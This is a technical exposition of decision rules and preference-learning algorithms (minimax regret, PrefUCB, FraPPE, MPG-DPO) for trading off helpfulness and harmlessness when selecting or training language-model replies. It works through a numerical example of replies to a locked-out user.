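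Both the worst-case rule and minimax regret depend on how the developer writes down the weights. Suppose the developer fixes the harmlessness weight at 1 and lets the helpfulness weight run from 0.43 to 1.5. The exchange rates are the same as before, so any two replies compare the same way at each rate, and the same replies survive. But the values are now multiplied by 1/0.7 at the low end and by 1/0.4 at the high end.

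| Reply | Worst-case value, harmlessness weight fixed at 1 | Largest regret, harmlessness weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.843 | 0.229 |
| C | 0.877 | 0.194 |
| D | 1.071 | 0.200 |

The two rules have swapped answers. The worst-case rule now picks D and minimax regret picks C, although the developer's views haven't changed.

A developer therefore has to fix the units before using either rule. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, follow the usual practice of giving the best possible outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. When scores run from 0 to 1, this makes the weights add up to 1, as in the first table. The convention is sensible, but it assumes that the gap between a perfect reply and a useless, harmful one matters equally under every weighting.

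Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding a reply can change the choice even when the new reply isn't chosen. If the weights again add up to 1 and we add a more detailed version of B with scores of 0.96 and 0.42, the new reply is worth 0.582 at the low end of the range and 0.744 at the high end. Its largest regret is 0.168, so the rule doesn't pick it. But it raises the best available value at the high end, which raises D's largest regret from 0.080 to 0.144. C's stays at 0.136, so the rule now picks C. The worst-case rule picked C before and still does, because a reply's worst-case value doesn't depend on the other replies.

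### The case for regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, defend minimax regret for planning problems in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They assume the user can specify a set of possible rewards but not the exact ones. The choice is between policies, which assign an action to each state, instead of between replies.

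Their main argument is that regret puts a limit on how much better another choice could have been. No other reply beats D by more than 0.08 at any weight in the developer's range. C is guaranteed a value of at least 0.608, but another reply could be 0.136 better. Regan and Boutilier also argue that the worst-case rule produces overly conservative policies. It concentrates on the least favourable rewards, even if no policy could do well under them, whereas regret penalises a policy only where another one would have done better.

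Language-model training provides some evidence for this. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study errors in the reward model rather than in trade-off weights, but they face the same choice between worst-case value and regret. Suppose a system can choose at random among three responses with estimated scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in these scores add up to at most 1. The worst possible error lowers the score of whichever response the system uses most, so the worst-case rule splits its choices equally between the top two. Wang and colleagues' formula for minimising regret gives a 60–40 split in favour of the top response. They prove more generally that the regret rule achieves at least as high a true average score as the worst-case rule whenever the reward model ranks the responses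 correctly, even if the gaps between their scores are wrong.

In their experiment, they trained a model with half a billion parameters and judged it with a second reward model that was not used in training. At its best point, the regret method improved the judge's score by 1.43, compared with 0.79 for the worst-case method and 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training method with no such protection. However, the 1.43 came from a version that also smoothed its estimates and allowed for larger errors as the model moved away from its starting point. A simpler version reached 1.17, above the worst-case method but below GRPO. The results are stronger evidence for using regret instead of worst-case value than for adding either to ordinary training.

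### Nondominated policies

With three surviving replies and two rows, calculating regret takes a few subtractions. Planning problems are much harder because they have so many possible policies. Even a problem with ten states and five actions has $5^{10}$ (nearly ten million) policies that fix one action for each state. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that finding the policy whose largest regret is smallest is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such problem.

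The search can at least skip most of the comparisons. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal under at least one possible reward function. When the uncertainty is about weights, this means potentially optimal, so B and D would be nondominated and C would not, although no single reply dominates it. Regret compares a choice with the best policy under some reward function, and that policy can always come from the nondominated set, so the three replies need to be compared only with B or D.

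Regan and Boutilier found that a small subset of the nondominated policies was enough to approximate minimax regret very closely. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they describe the full set as generally too large to be of much help, and they add and drop policies while the user answers questions. Oh and Kim speed up the search for the full set by dividing the possible reward functions into regions, one for each nondominated policy, and moving from each region to its neighbours.

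Oh and Kim explain that a system allowed to choose at random never needs a policy outside the nondominated set to minimise regret. Giving B a third of the time and D otherwise would reduce the largest regret from 0.080 to 0.053, if the developer is willing to judge the system by averages. A system that must commit to one reply may still need one that is never the best, as when the detailed version of B made C the minimax-regret choice.

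### Asking one more question

When the rules disagree, it is often sensible to ask the developer for more information. B has 0.40 more helpfulness than D and 0.40 less harmlessness. If the developer says this trade is worth making, the helpfulness weight is between 0.5 and 0.6, and B is the best reply throughout that range. If they say it isn't, the weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, and D is the best reply throughout. Either answer reduces the largest regret to zero and makes all three rules agree, even though the exact weight is still unknown.

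The most useful question is about the difference between the leading candidates. Asking instead whether the weight is above or below the midpoint, 0.45, would narrow the range more evenly but might not settle the choice. D is the best reply if the answer is "below", but B still has a possible regret of 0.04 if the answer is "above".

Regan and Boutilier tested this idea on 20 random planning problems with 50 unknown rewards each. A program truthfully answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reward exceeded some number. One strategy repeatedly halved the widest remaining range, which reduced the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of the original. Another focused on the rewards that mattered most to the current choice or its strongest rival. It left 67.8% of the width but brought the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policies were close to optimal within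 50 questions, and the later questions mostly confirmed this. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs, this strategy required questions about only 12% of the pairs. These counts are probably optimistic because real people make mistakes.

Braziunas and Boutilier treat asking and deciding as a single process, in which another question is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the effort of answering. The largest regret is the most that further questions could gain, so it can be used to decide when to stop asking. In the locked-door example, the developer should answer the questions, because a burglar would say that only helpfulness counts. The developer can't answer new questions for every request, so the system still needs a rule for cases that past answers don't settle.

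### When the scores are noisy

Suppose the scores are no longer exact, and each could be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. Because the weights add up to 1, a reply's value could also be wrong by up to 0.05, and the difference between two values by up to 0.10. B beats A by only 0.06 at the top of the range, and D beats E by 0.07, so the developer could no longer be sure of eliminating either A or E. An even smaller error could change the worst-case choice, since raising D's helpfulness from 0.40 to 0.42 lifts its worst-case value above C's.

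More testing can reduce the noise when the candidates are whole models. A model's true score is its average over all the prompts it might face, and each test prompt gives a noisy estimate of it. Testing costs money, so a developer wants to run most of the tests on the promising models. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler has to play each machine often enough to learn its payout without wasting money on the bad ones.

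Ma and colleagues study a bandit problem in which the developer has supplied $W$. In each round, the algorithm tries one model and receives its full score vector, which is noisy but right on average. The algorithm aims to try dominated models as rarely as possible. Bandit researchers also call the number of rounds spent on bad choices "regret", but "mistake count" is clearer here because "regret" has a different meaning in the decision rule.

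### How PrefUCB chooses

Their algorithm, the preference-directed upper confidence bound (PrefUCB), starts by trying each candidate once. It then repeats these steps in every round $t$:

1. For each candidate $a$ and each row $k$, it calculates the candidate's average value under that row so far and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The result is $\hat S_k(a)$. If the weights in a row are non-negative and add up to 1, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, this is just the ordinary weighted value.
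2. It works out an optimistic estimate for each row, the highest true value that is still reasonably consistent with the results so far.
3. It gives each candidate the lowest of its optimistic estimates.
4. It tries the candidate for which that number is highest, and updates the averages.

The optimistic estimate in the second step is the largest $q$ for which

$$n(a)\left[\hat S_k(a) \log \frac{\hat S_k(a)}{q} + \big(1-\hat S_k(a)\big) \log \frac{1-\hat S_k(a)}{1-q}\right] \le \log t,$$

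where $n(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the candidate. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a true average of $q$ would be from the average observed. As $n(a)$ grows, $q$ has to move closer to the observed average.

For example, suppose models B and D have the same average scores as the replies, and that by round 1,000 the algorithm has tried B 100 times and D 400 times and measured their averages exactly. B's lowest value is 0.59, and its optimistic estimate there is about 0.76. D's lowest value is slightly higher, at 0.60, but with four times as many trials its optimistic estimate is only about 0.69. The algorithm therefore ranks B above D in this round. If B really is worse on its weakest row, further trials will bring its estimate down. Optimism makes the algorithm explore because a candidate can stay near the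 top only if it is good or has had few trials.

### The guarantee

For each dominated candidate $a$, let $S_k(a)$ be its true rescaled value under row $k$. Ma and colleagues define its gap as

$$\Delta_a = \max_{a^*} \, \min_k \, \big[S_k(a^*) - S_k(a)\big],$$

where $a^*$ ranges over the undominated candidates that dominate it. In words, the gap is the margin by which its clearest superior beats it on the row where the two are closest. For models with the same scores as the replies, it is 0.06 for A and 0.07 for E. The theorem says that over $T$ rounds, the expected mistake count is at most of order

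$$\sum_{a \text{ dominated}} \left( \frac{M \log T}{\Delta_a^2} + 1 \right).$$

The number of mistakes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average number of mistakes per round approaches zero. The bound depends on the number of rows, not the number of objectives, which helps when a developer scores many qualities but describes the trade-offs with a few rows.

The proof compares a dominated candidate with the superior that defines its gap. After about $2\log T/\Delta_a^2$ trials of the dominated candidate, its optimistic estimate on each row is at most half a gap above its observed average. If that average is less than half a gap too high, the optimistic estimate is below the superior's true value on every row, so the candidate's lowest optimistic estimate is below the superior's lowest true value. As long as the superior's optimistic estimates aren't too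 low, the lowest of them is higher than the candidate's, and the algorithm won't choose the dominated candidate.

This can fail if the dominated candidate's average is far too high on some row, or if one of the superior's optimistic estimates falls below its true value. The proof limits the expected number of rounds lost to the first failure to $4M/\Delta_a^2$, and the number lost to the second to order $M\log T$, using a standard result on bandits with one objective. In the full calculation, then, $M$ doesn't multiply the leading term $2\log T/\Delta_a^2$, and the published theorem is looser than its proof. Ma and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce the dependence on $M$ when the rows are similar.

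The guarantee can be weak over realistic numbers of rounds. With gaps of 0.06 and 0.07, two rows and 10,000 rounds, the first two terms of the detailed bound allow about 12,700 mistakes, more than the number of rounds. Over a million rounds they allow about 17,200, or 1.7% of rounds. The algorithm should do better than this in practice, at least against A, because the difference that rules A out is the 0.198 between its worst-case value (0.410) and C's (0.608), not the 0.06 between A and B on their closest row.

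### Why it needs no list of survivors

As the trials accumulate, each candidate's lowest optimistic estimate approaches its worst-case value. PrefUCB is therefore a noisy version of the worst-case rule, and in the long run it would settle on C. A candidate that scores lower than another on every row also has a lower worst-case value, so it can't be the final choice. This is how the algorithm avoids A and E without checking whether B and D are undominated.

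C leads D by only 0.008, so by the same kind of calculation, the algorithm would need about 288,000 trials to separate them in a run of 10,000 rounds. It would keep trying both, and none of those trials would count as mistakes.

Avoiding dominated candidates is a modest goal that a simpler method also achieves. An ordinary single-objective bandit algorithm with fixed weights (0.45, 0.55) would also learn to avoid A and E, because a dominated candidate has a lower value at those weights than the candidate that dominates it. The standard bound on this algorithm's mistakes has no factor of $M$. Ma and colleagues correctly object that a single weighting can't check dominance in the other directions, but their mistake count doesn't require that check. The two methods choose different survivors, with the fixed weights leading to D and PrefUCB to C. Leaving the weights open doesn't require PrefUCB,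 so the reason for a developer to choose it is wanting the worst-case rule.

### Ties and shrinking gaps

The theorem assumes that for each dominated candidate, some undominated one beats it on every row, which Ma and colleagues call strict separability. A and E satisfy this assumption, but a tie on even one row can break it.

Suppose one row puts all the weight on helpfulness and another puts all of it on harmlessness. One model has average scores of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and another has 0.5 and 0.7. The first dominates the second, but both have a worst-case value of 0.5. After enough trials, PrefUCB compares them only on helpfulness, where they tie, so it will use the worse model in about half of the rounds.

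Ma and colleagues compare their assumption to the usual requirement of a positive gap in single-objective bandits. This comparison makes the assumption look a little milder than it is. With one objective, a candidate with no gap is as good as the best, so choosing it loses nothing. Here the second model has no gap on helpfulness, but choosing it loses 0.1 of harmlessness every time. The fixed middle weighting handles this case because it gives harmlessness some weight and so favours the first model.

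Strict separability is also stronger than necessary. If the second model scored (0.3, 0.8), it would tie on harmlessness and break the assumption, but PrefUCB would still reject it because its worst-case value is 0.3 against 0.5. A tie causes trouble only when it leaves a dominated candidate with the highest or joint-highest worst-case value in the pool.

Near-ties weaken the guarantee gradually. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials in the bound, and at a gap of 0.01 the leading term is already about 184,000 for a run of 10,000 rounds. Ma and colleagues also give a bound that counts each mistake in proportion to its gap, with $\Delta_a$ in place of $\Delta_a^2$. Choosing a candidate with a gap of 0.001 in all 10,000 rounds then gives a total loss of only 10. This is reasonable if the candidate is almost as good on every row. But the gap measures only the closest row, so a candidate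 with the same total loss could be much less harmless in each round.

More trials also can't correct a biased score. If a reward model consistently overrates instructions for picking locks, PrefUCB's estimates will converge on the wrong average. Scoring a fixed reply again with the same reward model usually returns the same number, so PrefUCB suits choosing among models much better than choosing among the five replies.

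### Finding the whole undominated set

Some developers need the full list of survivors, for example because each user will later set their own weight. *FraPPE* (Das, Shukla and Basu, 2025) presents an algorithm for this task. The developer supplies a preference cone and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The algorithm keeps testing until it can return exactly the undominated candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$.

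At each step, FraPPE treats its current estimates as true and works out how to divide the next trials so as to rule out the most plausible wrong answers. This follows a result that no algorithm with the same reliability can do without an average of at least

$$H \log \frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

trials. The number $H$ measures how hard it is to tell the true scores from the nearest set of scores that would give a different answer. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises this minimum by about 76%. Das and colleagues prove that FraPPE approaches the minimum as $\delta$ goes to zero.

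FraPPE's main advance is in computing time. An earlier method for arbitrary cones was too slow to run on the standard test problems, and another, which handled only Pareto dominance, took time that grew exponentially with the number of objectives. Each of FraPPE's calculations takes time of order $KL\min(K, L)$ for $K$ candidates and $L$ objectives. In tests on artificial data and on results from a study of Covid-19 booster vaccines, FraPPE stopped after roughly a fifth or a sixth as many trials as its rivals.

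Finding the full list can require much more testing than meeting PrefUCB's goal. To include C, an algorithm has to establish that D doesn't dominate it, and the only evidence is the difference of 0.008 at the top of the range. PrefUCB never has to settle this, because both models are acceptable choices. It suits a service that answers real users while it learns, where every round spent on a dominated model gives a user a worse answer. FraPPE suits a developer who tests models privately before release, when mistakes don't affect users. It also has a rule for when to stop testing, which PrefUCB lacks.

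## Learning the set of weights from comparisons

PrefUCB and FraPPE need a weight set specified in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead learn one from a user's choices. Their training method is called multidimensional preference-guided online direct preference optimisation (MPG-DPO). "Online" means the language model keeps generating new replies during training and a rater keeps comparing them, so each comparison can influence the next.

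The aim is to avoid asking for comparisons whose outcome already follows from earlier ones. MPG-DPO's guarantee covers only this choice of comparisons, not whether they identify the user's weights.

### From choices to weights

Each comparison gives a preference direction, the score difference from the rejected reply to the preferred one. MPG-DPO scales it to length 1. If $x_s$ is the scaled direction from round $s$, the cone after $t$ rounds is

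$$\mathcal{C}_t = \mathrm{cone}\big\{x_s : s \le t,\ \min_k \, w_{s-1,k} \cdot (-x_s) \le \tau \big\},$$

where "cone" means every combination of the listed directions in non-negative amounts, and $w_{s-1,k}$ is row $k$ of the matrix $W$ as it stood before the comparison.

The inequality is meant to filter out mistaken answers. Since $-x_s$ stands for the opposite choice, MPG-DPO discards a direction only if every row favours the opposite choice by more than $\tau$, which is 0.1 by default. It can therefore keep the direction from a wrong answer if the margin in any row is $\tau$ or less. The filter also applies only to the cone. The algorithm still trains the language model on every label, including those whose directions it has discarded.

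Suppose a user first prefers B, the latch instructions, to A, the burglar's manual, and then prefers B to C. The directions, before scaling, are (−0.10, 0.30) and (0.20, −0.12). Preferring B to A means the helpfulness weight is at most 0.75, and preferring B to C means it is at least 0.375. The rows of $W$ are therefore (0.75, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.625). (MPG-DPO scales rows to length 1 instead of making them sum to 1, but this doesn't affect the cone.) If the user then picked E over D, D would score higher under both rows, by 0.71 and 1.00 when scaled to length 1, so the screen would reject the answer.

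With more than two objectives, finding the rows takes more work. MPG-DPO uses the double-description method, a standard procedure for converting a cone's generating directions into the inequalities that define it. The method adds one direction at a time, keeping the extreme weight vectors that give the new direction a value of at least zero, dropping the others, and creating new ones on the new boundary of the allowed region.

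The cone is of little use until it has enough directions. After one comparison it is a single ray, so one reply dominates another only if their difference lies exactly along that ray. With five objectives, the algorithm can't discard anything until it has at least five linearly independent directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with a cone built from comparisons collected before training.

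### Choosing the next question

In each round, the language model generates several replies to a new prompt, eight by default. MPG-DPO obtains scores only for the two replies it sends to the rater, so it first has to predict the score vectors of all eight. A small, frozen text encoder turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called features. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, then predicts each score as a weighted sum of the features. Since scoring a reply with an automatic judge takes little effort, a developer could also score all eight and use the regression mainly to smooth out the judge's noise.

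For each row $k$, the predicted advantage of reply $y$ over reply $y'$ and the margin of error are

$$\hat m_k(y, y') = \frac{w_k \cdot [\hat z(y) - \hat z(y')]}{\lVert w_k \rVert_1}, \qquad c_k(y, y') = \frac{\alpha_t \, \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(y') \rVert_{V_t^{-1}}}{\lVert w_k \rVert_1}.$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted score vector and $\lVert w_k \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $w_k$. The matrix $V_t$ accumulates the features of the replies scored so far. The margin $c_k$ is wide when two replies differ in ways that the earlier ones didn't. The multiplier $\alpha_t$ sets the overall level of caution. The advantage has lower bound $\mathrm{L}_k = \hat m_k - c_k$ and upper bound $\mathrm{U}_k = \hat m_k + c_k$.

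The filter drops a reply $y$ if the pool contains another reply $y'$ for which

$$\min_k \mathrm{L}_k(y', y) > 0,$$

so that $y'$ is confidently better on every row. Among the replies that remain, MPG-DPO chooses the pair that maximises

$$\min\Big\{ \max_k \mathrm{L}_k(y, y'),\ -\min_k \mathrm{U}_k(y, y') \Big\}.$$

The first term measures how strongly some row favours $y$, and the second how strongly some row favours $y'$. Taking the smaller of the two means that a pair ranks highly only if each reply has a row that strongly favours it.

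In the locked-door example, assume the predictions are exact and the margins of error are zero. D beats E on both rows, so the filter drops E. The remaining pairs compare as follows.

| Pair | First reply's advantage at (0.75, 0.25) | First reply's advantage at (0.375, 0.625) | Strength of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.150 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.120 | −0.150 | 0.120 |
| A and D | 0.200 | −0.250 | 0.200 |
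| B and C | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| C and D | 0.080 | −0.100 | 0.080 |

The user therefore has to choose between the burglar's manual response and the locksmith response. If they pick D, the new direction is (−0.50, 0.70). Its dot product is −0.20 with the first row and 0.25 with the second. The double-description method keeps the second row and replaces the first with (0.583, 0.417), the weighted average of the two rows whose dot product with the new direction is zero. The helpfulness weight is now between 0.375 and 0.583.

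B now beats A on both rows, and the next comparison is B against D. If the user picks D again, the range narrows to 0.375–0.5, where D is always at least as good as any other reply. Comparing C with E would narrow the range further, because the preference between them switches at a weight of about 0.42. MPG-DPO skips this comparison because E has already lost to D.

After each answer, the algorithm updates the language model by DPO. It uses the cone only to select which replies the rater compares, not to choose the replies that users of the finished system receive. This limits the damage from a bad cone, because the model still learns from the rater's real choices. However, if the filter wrongly drops a good reply, the rater never sees it.

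### When a learned weight is negative

Both rows were positive in the example because one of the user's choices gave up some helpfulness and the other gave up some harmlessness. Suppose the first two choices had been B over A and D over E instead. The directions are (−0.10, 0.30) and (0.05, 0.10), so the weights have to satisfy

$$-w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 0.$$

The extreme solutions are proportional to (3, 1) and (−2, 1), and (−2, 1) gives helpfulness a negative weight. The user picked the more harmless reply both times, so their choices are consistent with wanting less helpfulness.

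Marinescu and colleagues include the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) as extra trades, which would prevent this by changing the rows to (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1). Zhang and colleagues leave the unit vectors out, but they allow for negative weights by dividing by the sum of absolute weights, which keeps the formulas valid.

Leaving out the unit vectors helps with some objectives. Conciseness is one of the five qualities that Zhang and colleagues score, and a user who likes long answers has a negative weight on it. The unit vectors would make that preference impossible to learn. It is hard to imagine a user who wants less correctness, so a sensible compromise is to add unit vectors only for the objectives that everybody wants more of.

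When the labels and scores are right, every direction in the cone is a change that the user would accept, so a negative weight makes the filter keep too many replies but doesn't make it discard the wrong ones. Suppose two replies are equally harmless and one is more helpful by 0.10. With the rows scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, this difference changes the weighted score by 0.075 on one row and −0.067 on the other. The filter keeps both replies, and MPG-DPO may ask about a choice that Pareto dominance would have settled. The answer would at least add the missing direction to the cone.

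The limit on the number of rows is a bigger worry. In five dimensions, 20 preference directions can require as many as 170 rows, but the implementation keeps at most eight by default. Dropping rows widens the cone, so the filter can discard replies that the user's choices did not rule out. If the algorithm dropped the row (3, 1) in the example, only (−2, 1) would remain, and a bare refusal would beat all five replies to the locked-out user. Keeping eight rows makes such an extreme result unlikely, but the mathematical analysis assumes that the algorithm keeps every row.

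### What the theorem counts

Call a question wasted if at least one of its two replies is dominated under the cone that the algorithm had when it asked. Theorem 1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of wasted questions among the first $T$ is at most

$$\frac{12\,\bar\alpha_T^2\,\kappa\,p}{\Delta^2}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{2T}{\lambda p}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty, and $\Delta$ and $\kappa$ come from two assumptions about the replies. The quantity $\bar\alpha_T$ is an upper limit on the multiplier $\alpha_t$, and its square also grows with $\log T$. Proposition 1 follows: of $T$ questions, all but order $\log^2 T$ compare two undominated replies.

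The proof assumes that every margin of error is wide enough in every round, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The filter then never drops an undominated reply. If a dominated reply survives and reaches the rater, its comparison with a better reply must still have been uncertain, so the margin of error between them is at least half of $\Delta$. The assumption behind $\kappa$ implies that there was also uncertainty about the two replies sent to the rater. Scoring those two reduces the uncertainty, and the total reduction over $T$ rounds is at most $3p\log(1 + 2T/\lambda p)$, so the number of wasted questions is limited.

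The bound on wasted questions is very high in practice. The encoder that Zhang and colleagues use normally outputs 768 features. With that many features, no noise in the scores, $\Delta = 0.1$, $\kappa = 2$ and default values for the other settings, the bound is larger than the number of questions asked until $T$ reaches about 20 million. Noise in the scores makes this threshold much higher. The theorem therefore describes how waste grows in the very long run and doesn't predict what one user would experience. Zhang and colleagues present it as a "supporting explanation" of the filter and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful.

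### Do generated replies meet the assumptions?

The assumption behind $\Delta$ strengthens the strict separability that Ma and colleagues assume. For every dominated reply, some undominated reply must beat it by at least $\Delta$ on every row. The same $\Delta$ must apply in every round, even though each round brings new replies and a slightly different cone.

Generated text probably breaks this assumption often. Eight replies to one prompt from the same model can be nearly identical, and one may be only slightly better than another. Training is likely to make the replies more alike. Exact copies don't break the assumption, because neither dominates the other.

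Another problem is that a new preference direction often lies on the edge of the cone it helps to create. After the user picked D over B, one row became (0.5, 0.5), which gives D and B the same value. D dominates B, but its advantage on that row is zero, so the filter can't drop B. If the same five replies kept coming up, the user of MPG-DPO would have to compare B and D again every time. In real training the replies change, so an exact repeat is unlikely, but trades close to ones the user has already accepted will keep turning up, and these have small gaps.

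The assumption behind $\kappa$ is called coverage. It concerns a dominated reply that reaches the rater and the rival that beats it most clearly. The algorithm's uncertainty about the difference between the two mustn't be much greater than its uncertainty about the pair it asks about. In symbols, for a selected reply $i$ and its rival $j$,

$$\lVert \phi(y_j) - \phi(y_i) \rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}} \le \kappa\, q_t,$$

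where $q_t$ is the sum of $\lVert \phi(y) \rVert^2_{V_t^{-1}}$ over the two replies in the question. Without this condition, the algorithm could keep asking about familiar replies and never learn enough about an unfamiliar one to see that it is better.

Coverage seems more plausible for text, because replies to the same prompt share a subject and often a style, so their features are probably similar. Zhang and colleagues show that coverage holds if no reply in the pool is much more uncertain than the queried pair. They also point out that their rule for choosing pairs doesn't guarantee it. The rule works slightly against it, because both of its terms subtract the margin of error. Between two equally strong disagreements, it therefore selects the one with the smaller margin.

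The theorem also assumes that each score is a fixed linear function of the encoder's features, plus noise that averages to zero. This is at best an approximation for a score like correctness, which can depend on a single digit in a long answer.

### A guarantee relative to the learned cone

The theorem only concerns whether a reply is dominated under the learned cone, and it can hold even when that cone is wrong. So even if all the assumptions hold, it doesn't show that MPG-DPO learns what the user wants.

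For example, if a developer forgot to reverse the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, which mark the more harmful response, the preference directions would point towards harm. The screen would not detect the error, because it only compares new directions with old ones. MPG-DPO would then drop replies for being too harmless. As long as the gap and coverage assumptions held for this cone, the resulting questions would still count as useful under the theorem.

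A cone with almost no information does even better by this measure. If the cone is a single ray, hardly any reply dominates another, so hardly any question counts as wasted. Under Proposition 1, all questions about undominated replies also count the same, however much their answers reveal. The proposition doesn't give the number of labels the language model needs to reach a given quality.

Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the learned cones, and that recovering the user's true cone or showing that the true reward converges requires further conditions.

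### What it takes to recover the weights

The main extra condition is control over which pairs the user compares. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) studied users whose preferences follow a weighted sum with non-negative weights. If the pairs come from a fixed source and the answers contain no errors, an algorithm can efficiently learn to predict the user's answers to new pairs from that source. But for many such sources, it can't efficiently recover the weights. In the extreme case where every pair resembles D and E, with one reply better on both objectives, the user gives the same answers whatever the weights are.

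Noise makes even prediction difficult. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer to a comparison is almost random when the two replies have nearly equal value, and Ge and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the accuracy required. They also cite a more favourable result by Zhu and colleagues for cases where the score differences vary enough in every direction.

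If the algorithm can construct any pair, it can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise. MPG-DPO has less freedom because it can only choose pairs from the replies that the language model produced.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, achieve a guarantee about the user's real preferences in planning problems such as choosing a route. Their system knows how every policy scores on each of $k$ objectives. The user compares two policies at a time and answers "indistinguishable" if their values differ by at most $\epsilon$. The method has three steps:

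1. It finds the best policy for each single objective and asks the user to compare them. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. It picks other policies whose score vectors differ from the benchmark's in as many independent ways as possible. For each one, it searches for a lottery between the benchmark and doing nothing that the user can't distinguish from that policy. If the lottery uses the benchmark 60% of the time, the policy is worth about 0.6 times as much as the benchmark.
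3. It solves the resulting linear equations for the weights and computes the best policy under them.

This takes on the order of $k\log(k/\epsilon)$ comparisons. With a suitable setting of one parameter, the chosen policy's value to the user is within order $k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3}$ of the best possible. Because of the cube root, halving this bound requires answers eight times as precise.

Shao and colleagues bound the loss from using the learned weights, but not how far those weights are from the true ones. If the available policies hardly differ on some objective, the comparisons reveal little about its weight, and an error in that weight makes little difference to the user. The loss is usually the right thing to measure when a system has to choose a reply. But the error could matter later if a new model's replies differed much more on that objective.

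Their method would be hard to use for harmlessness. It requires that doing nothing score zero on every objective, and they suggest that for ChatGPT, doing nothing would mean giving no answer. But giving no answer is about as harmless as a reply can be, so its harmlessness score would be near 1. A developer could instead score every reply relative to giving no answer, but most harmlessness scores would then be negative, which the method doesn't allow.

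In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) do limit the error in the weights themselves. They asked people to compare the results of possible policies for allocating donor hearts, with each result described by six measures such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. Their algorithm first chooses questions that cut through the centre of the set of weights not yet ruled out, then switches to a slower procedure that is certain to finish.

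The second procedure finds the user's weights by finding their favourite outcome profile. This works when all the profiles have length 1, because the profile with the highest weighted value then points in the same direction as the weights. The algorithm covers the possible profiles with a fine grid and uses the user's answers to sort a random sample of the profiles on it. It then eliminates every profile that, given this order, cannot be better than the current favourite.

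For $d$ objectives, the learned weight vector is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, when both have length 1, after an expected number of questions of order

$$d^2 \log^2(1/\epsilon)\,\log\big(d\log(1/\epsilon)\big).$$

No method can learn the weights with fewer than order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons. With six objectives and $\epsilon = 0.05$, these expressions come to roughly 930 and 18 before constant factors. The 26 people who completed the study needed 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

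The guarantee requires non-negative weights, error-free answers and the option to answer that two profiles are tied. The algorithm must also be able to use any profile in a comparison, including ones that no policy could achieve. Noise in the answers makes the learned weights considerably less accurate. In simulations with a target error of 0.05, the error stayed below 0.35 at the highest noise level tested. An error of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between the learned weights and the true ones.

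Inventing profiles was reasonable for heart transplants because deaths on the waiting list and miles travelled mean something on their own. But a language model can't reliably write a reply that scores exactly 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harmlessness, and few users could compare those scores without seeing the replies.

Zilberstein and colleagues also allow for small errors in the first stage of their algorithm. When a user prefers one profile to another, and $x$ is the preferred profile minus the other, the algorithm keeps every weight vector for which $w \cdot x \ge -\delta$. The true weights therefore stay in the set as long as no answer is off by more than $\delta$. Once a direction has passed the screen, MPG-DPO requires $w \cdot x \ge 0$ with no allowance for error, so a slightly wrong score can exclude the user's true weights, and later comparisons can't restore them.

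## What wrong and conflicting labels do to the learned weights

A label is wrong when the user's true weights give the rejected reply the higher value. A method that treats labels as hard limits therefore rules out the true weights at the first wrong label. Zhang and colleagues don't work through such a case. The numbers below come from applying their formulas, and those of the other papers, to the five made-up replies to the locked-out user.

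### One wrong label

Suppose the user's true helpfulness weight is 0.45. Then D, the locksmith reply, is worth 0.675 to them, and B, the latch instructions, is worth 0.635. They should pick D, but people sometimes pick the worse option when the values are close. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with value gaps multiplied by 10, they pick B with probability $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or about 40% of the time.

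The label "B over D" requires a helpfulness weight of at least 0.5, which excludes 0.45. A second label, which is correct, prefers B to A, the burglar's manual, and requires a weight of at most 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, B is never worse than any other reply, and each of the others is worse than B somewhere in the range, so B dominates them and is the only reply left. The developer has then discarded the reply that the user likes best, even though one of the two labels was correct.

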